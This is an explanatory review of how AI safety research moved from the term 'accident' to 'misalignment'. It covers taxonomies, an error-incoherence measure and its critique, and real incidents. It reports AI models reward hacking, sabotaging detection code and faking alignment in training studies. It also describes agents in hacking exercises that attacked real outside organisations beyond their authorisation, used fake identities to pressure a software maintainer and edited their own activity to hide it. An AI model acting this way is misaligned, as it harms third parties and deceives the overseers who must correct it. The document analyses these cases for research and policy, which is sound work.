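- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or systems, and which no change to a single one of them would have prevented.

What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called accidents are now split into misalignment and mistakes, which call for different remedies. For mistakes, where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment. A misaligned system may work against its overseers, so the researchers treat it as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security, and recommend monitoring it and limiting what it can access. This difference is probably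 the best reason for having a separate word, since a test that catches a mistake may not catch a system that behaves well only during tests.

They set mistakes aside for the rest of the paper, arguing that safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They add that mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, and that many people are already working to make AI more capable. The exceptions they consider most plausible are military systems, where competition might lead to reckless deployment, and research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it. Those are large exceptions, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had cited competitive pressure as a reason safety engineering gets neglected.

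The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system qualifies if it produced the harmful output for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers wouldn't endorse, even if it can't state what it knows. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the system or its training, such as faulty training data or a hidden bias that researchers could detect only by examining the system's internal workings. A program that rejects loan applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, as is an assistant that praises an argument because the user likes it. An assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has instead made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

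This sense of the word is hard to apply consistently. One of their own examples of a mistake is an AI system that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. If the cause was a joke in the training data that nobody had marked as one, the reason was arguably intrinsic, which would make the advice misaligned. Few people outside the field would also recognise the sense in which a biased loan program knowingly defies its developer.

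Here is roughly where the five problems from 2016 would go. The placement of reward hacking follows the paper closely, but the other four placements involve some interpretation.

| 2016 problem | Nearest 2025 area | How good is the fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Misalignment or mistake | Doubtful: it depends on whether the system had the information to foresee the damage |
| Reward hacking | Misalignment | Good |
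| Scalable oversight | Misalignment, as part of the remedy | Doubtful: this is a difficulty in supervising systems, and poor supervision can lead to mistakes too |
| Safe exploration | Mistake | Fairly good, if the robot doesn't know that wet mops and sockets are dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Mistake or misalignment | Doubtful: a system may misread a new situation, or read it correctly and pursue the wrong goal |

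Reward hacking fits because Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment, flawed specification and goal misgeneralisation, and cite the 2016 paper for the first. Concrete Problems in AI Safety never set out to describe misalignment, but it has become a reference for one of its causes. Its example of a misinformed power-grid agent, however, now illustrates a mistake rather than misalignment. In the 2025 version, which Shah and colleagues present as a typical mistake, an agent overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

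Side effects are the hardest to classify, as they were under Christiano's definition. If an AI knows its plan has a harmful side effect, an overseer can in principle ask about it, and trying to hide it would be misalignment. If the AI designs a new compound whose destructive properties surprise everyone, the harm is a mistake.

### How far the change went

Some recent work contrasts misuse with "misalignment" instead of "accident", as in the title of *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), divides the causes of risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. In 2016, *Concrete Problems* used "accidents" as the name for its whole subject. The chapter instead treats accidents as a "risk amplifier" that, like competitive pressure and corporate indifference, makes every kind of harm more likely.

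Governments have been reading a different scheme in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control. An invented legal citation and an AI system that escapes human control therefore fall into the same category, much as small and large accidents did in 2016.

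Bengio and colleagues put failure on unfamiliar inputs, which the 2016 paper called distributional shift, under reliability. They discuss reward hacking under loss of control, because a system that finds loopholes in its tests could hide a dangerous ability. They treat misalignment as a condition that makes loss of control more likely, not as a separate category, and define it as having goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". This definition partly answers Khlaaf's objection, because a system that faithfully carries out a developer's antisocial plan could be misaligned under it but not under Google DeepMind's.

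Counts of word use would be a better test than a handful of prominent documents. The closest study is *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), which covers 424 articles from OpenAI's website published between December 2015 and July 2025. "Alignment" doesn't appear in the articles from 2015 to 2017. It appears between two and five times a year from 2018 to 2021, then 57 times in 2022 and 40 times in 2024. But "safe" and its variants appear 687 times in 2024, so "alignment" has hardly displaced the older, broader word.

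Wilfley and colleagues' table of yearly counts has no row for "accident" or "misalignment", and there seems to be no published comparison of the two. The evidence that "misalignment" replaced "accident" consists of examples like those above. Even a direct count would require checking how each word was used, because words change their meaning. Wilfley and colleagues found 143 uses of "policy" in OpenAI's articles from 2017, more than in any later year they studied, but most had nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

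## Do real failures look like accidents or like misalignment?

The early cases look mostly like accidents, although investigators blamed people and companies more than algorithms. Some failures of recent AI agents are much harder to classify, and one company has changed how it classifies its own agents' failures.

### Two crashes and a cancer adviser

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three of the five problems from the 2016 paper with real cases. Raji and Dobbe wrote it for a 2020 workshop, so it predates today's AI agents.

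For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes, because companies improve self-driving software by collecting data on public roads. One was the Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had linked to a disabled brake and commercial pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board also examined how Uber supervised its test drivers. The test driver in the crash had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Managers could check drivers' behaviour afterwards, but "they rarely did so". The board officially attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture".

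The other crash, in Florida in May 2016, killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. The system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, so the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have taken over but didn't. The board listed over-reliance on automation among the main causes, and found that Tesla's use of the steering wheel to check drivers' attention was ineffective.

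For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to advise cancer doctors. A Houston cancer centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient before the programme closed. Raji and Dobbe also criticise Watson for failing to adapt to a new cancer drug in 2018, but that can't have caused the closure, since the article they cite for the closure appeared in 2017. It's also unclear whether Watson's failure was an accident as the 2016 paper defines the term, since that definition requires harm.

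Their example of side effects is a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize. This contest to improve the company's film recommendations allegedly exposed customers' private viewing records. They argue that whoever controls a system sometimes knowingly chooses an objective that is bad for other people. Khlaaf's objection to alignment, described in the previous section, is similar.

A few hand-picked cases can't show what usually goes wrong. Accident investigators also look for causes that somebody can correct, which may lead them to focus on management. A better safety culture at Tesla would not by itself have made the software detect the truck. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that a system was pursuing a goal of its own, and the poor design extended well beyond the objective function and the training data.

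### Random errors and consistent ones

With language models, the systems behind chatbots, researchers can repeat the same task dozens of times and compare the failures. If a model goes wrong in the same way every time, it may have the wrong aim. If it goes wrong differently each time, it probably isn't aiming at anything in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement by splitting a model's error into two parts:

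error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half averages 0, so it has no bias. Its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 1. Both models have a total error of 4.

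In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests the repaired code passed and compared the results with a perfect score.

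Their most consistent finding is that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This is partly because hard questions take longer, so they also compared answers to the same question. The answers that took longer than the median were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their ability to identify that point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

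Averaging several answers reduces variance. In the example above, averaging four independent answers would cut it from 4 to 1. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect using 320 answers per question from o4-mini, but they point out that averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

They predict from these results that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

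Hägele and colleagues use "accident" more narrowly than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which counted reward hacking as one of its main kinds of accident. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. Reward hacking comes from the second, so they contrast it with industrial accidents and recommend more research on it.

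Their experiments were also unlikely to find much reward hacking, because the measure requires a known right answer and the researchers believed their tasks had no serious faults in the objective. They say they would expect bias from a faulty objective to dominate as models improve. The measure would also miss deceptive alignment, because a system that behaves well whenever researchers measure it shows no consistent error.

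Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed criticism in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times scored 1.000, the maximum incoherence. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times scored 0.125, and one that chose each option three times scored 0.940. On multiple-choice questions, the code's "average" answer is almost exactly the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, there is no bias, and every error counts as variance.

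This can make a better model look worse. Suppose we ask two models the same two questions, nine times each. The weak model gets the first right six times and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. It departs from its usual answer 3 times and makes 12 errors, so its incoherence is about 3/12, or 0.25. The strong model gets each question right eight times. Its only two errors are also its only departures from its usual answers, so its incoherence is about 1.

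Graham and colleagues rescored the original data with four more common measures of inconsistency. In each of three model families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, even on the hardest questions.

That seriously weakens the claim that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, if "incoherent" is supposed to describe the model. The measure still works as a description of errors, since a model that is right eight times out of nine does fail inconsistently. The finding about long reasoning is weakened less, because the two groups were about equally accurate in the comparison within questions. But a high score doesn't mean that a model is erratic, and it doesn't show how often the model fails or how much damage it does.

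No one seems to have published a rerun of the Hot Mess experiments on newer models. But Graham and colleagues put 175 questions to 16 chat models, some from 2026, and asked each question 20 times. They chose short, clear questions where a contradiction would be hard to excuse, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. On average, a model took the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 would mean complete consistency. This suggests that recent models seldom contradict themselves on simple questions with high stakes, which is compatible with the finding about long tasks.

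### When cheating spreads

In the November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking can lead to something worse. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end a test program early so that every test appeared to have passed.

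The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent.

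*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, kept misalignment about as low as in the runs without cheating. The researchers then tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, using invented documents. The model professed this belief even under adversarial questioning, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

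In another experiment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack, in which a model could complete its task only by attacking an outside company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models tested, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, did so.

If results like these hold up in normal training, "accident" can describe the cause of a failure and "misalignment" its effect. A reward that reinforces cheating is poor design in the 2016 paper's sense, and the resulting model is misaligned in most later senses. Amodei and colleagues expected a robot with a faulty reward to exploit the fault, but they didn't discuss whether it would also become more willing to sabotage unrelated work. However, inoculation prompting can largely remove this wider effect without changing the reward or the cheating.

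The 2025 study shows only that this can happen, since the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. Broad misalignment also doesn't have to involve a stable goal. Graham and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. When they asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. That model had learned from examples, without reinforcement learning. It had also become worse at arithmetic problems, so the training may simply have damaged it.

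### Agents that acted against outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged it, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

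AISI called this the clearest real-world case of "autonomy and deception" it had seen without specific prompting. It explained the deception as a by-product of persistence at a difficult task. Faulty prompts had made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, and the instructions didn't forbid deceiving people. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

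The agent worked towards the same end throughout, unlike an AI distracted by poetry, yet the Hot Mess measure would class this failure mainly as random error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If those runs are scored 1 and the others 0, with 0 as the target, the average is 0.21. That gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.17, so the incoherence is 0.79. This is only a rough illustration because the runs weren't identical. But it shows that behaviour can vary a lot between runs and still be purposeful within a run, and a single purposeful run may be enough to do harm.

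Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment depends on whether a system knowingly causes harm, but AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Anthropic had just faced the same question about three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

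In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that description and blamed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they had written.

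For the new assessment, Anthropic mainly read what the models had done and how they had explained it, but it also restarted them partway through the recorded incidents with some details changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. It was careless not to check, but its failure looks more like a mistake about permission, while Mythos 5's looks more like misalignment.

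Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reached a similar conclusion about the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern. This comes fairly close to what Google DeepMind means by "knowingly", although a model's answer to a question doesn't prove what guided its actions.

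AISI (2026) now says that alignment failures contributed to the incident. It defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. This definition is broad enough to include many of the robustness problems in the 2016 paper.

### The dispute over "going rogue"

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to headlines like Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He thinks that humanlike language makes AI harder to control. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, quotes him as saying that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He probably meant Anthropic's disclosures of 30 July, since AISI didn't publish its report until 4 August.

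Seth is right that people had told the models to break into something, and in Anthropic's exercises the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. But the instructions didn't tell the models to attack real companies, and AISI never asked for fake identities. When an agent does its task and harms something its instructions didn't mention, that harm is what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls a negative side effect. AISI's account, in which deception was a by-product of the task, also fits that category. The two descriptions are more similar than they sound, and much of the disagreement is about whether such language shifts responsibility away from people.

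Kate Crawford, who in 2016 criticised the focus on superintelligence, raised that concern earlier in 2026, before either set of incidents became public. Ahmed quotes her phrase "accountability laundering" and her description of a "shell game" in which nobody can say which of the designer, deployer, business customer or user is responsible.

In these cases, the organisations called the behaviour misalignment but also admitted faults of their own. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised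 the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. In the most serious case, the project's maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, kept the malicious code out.
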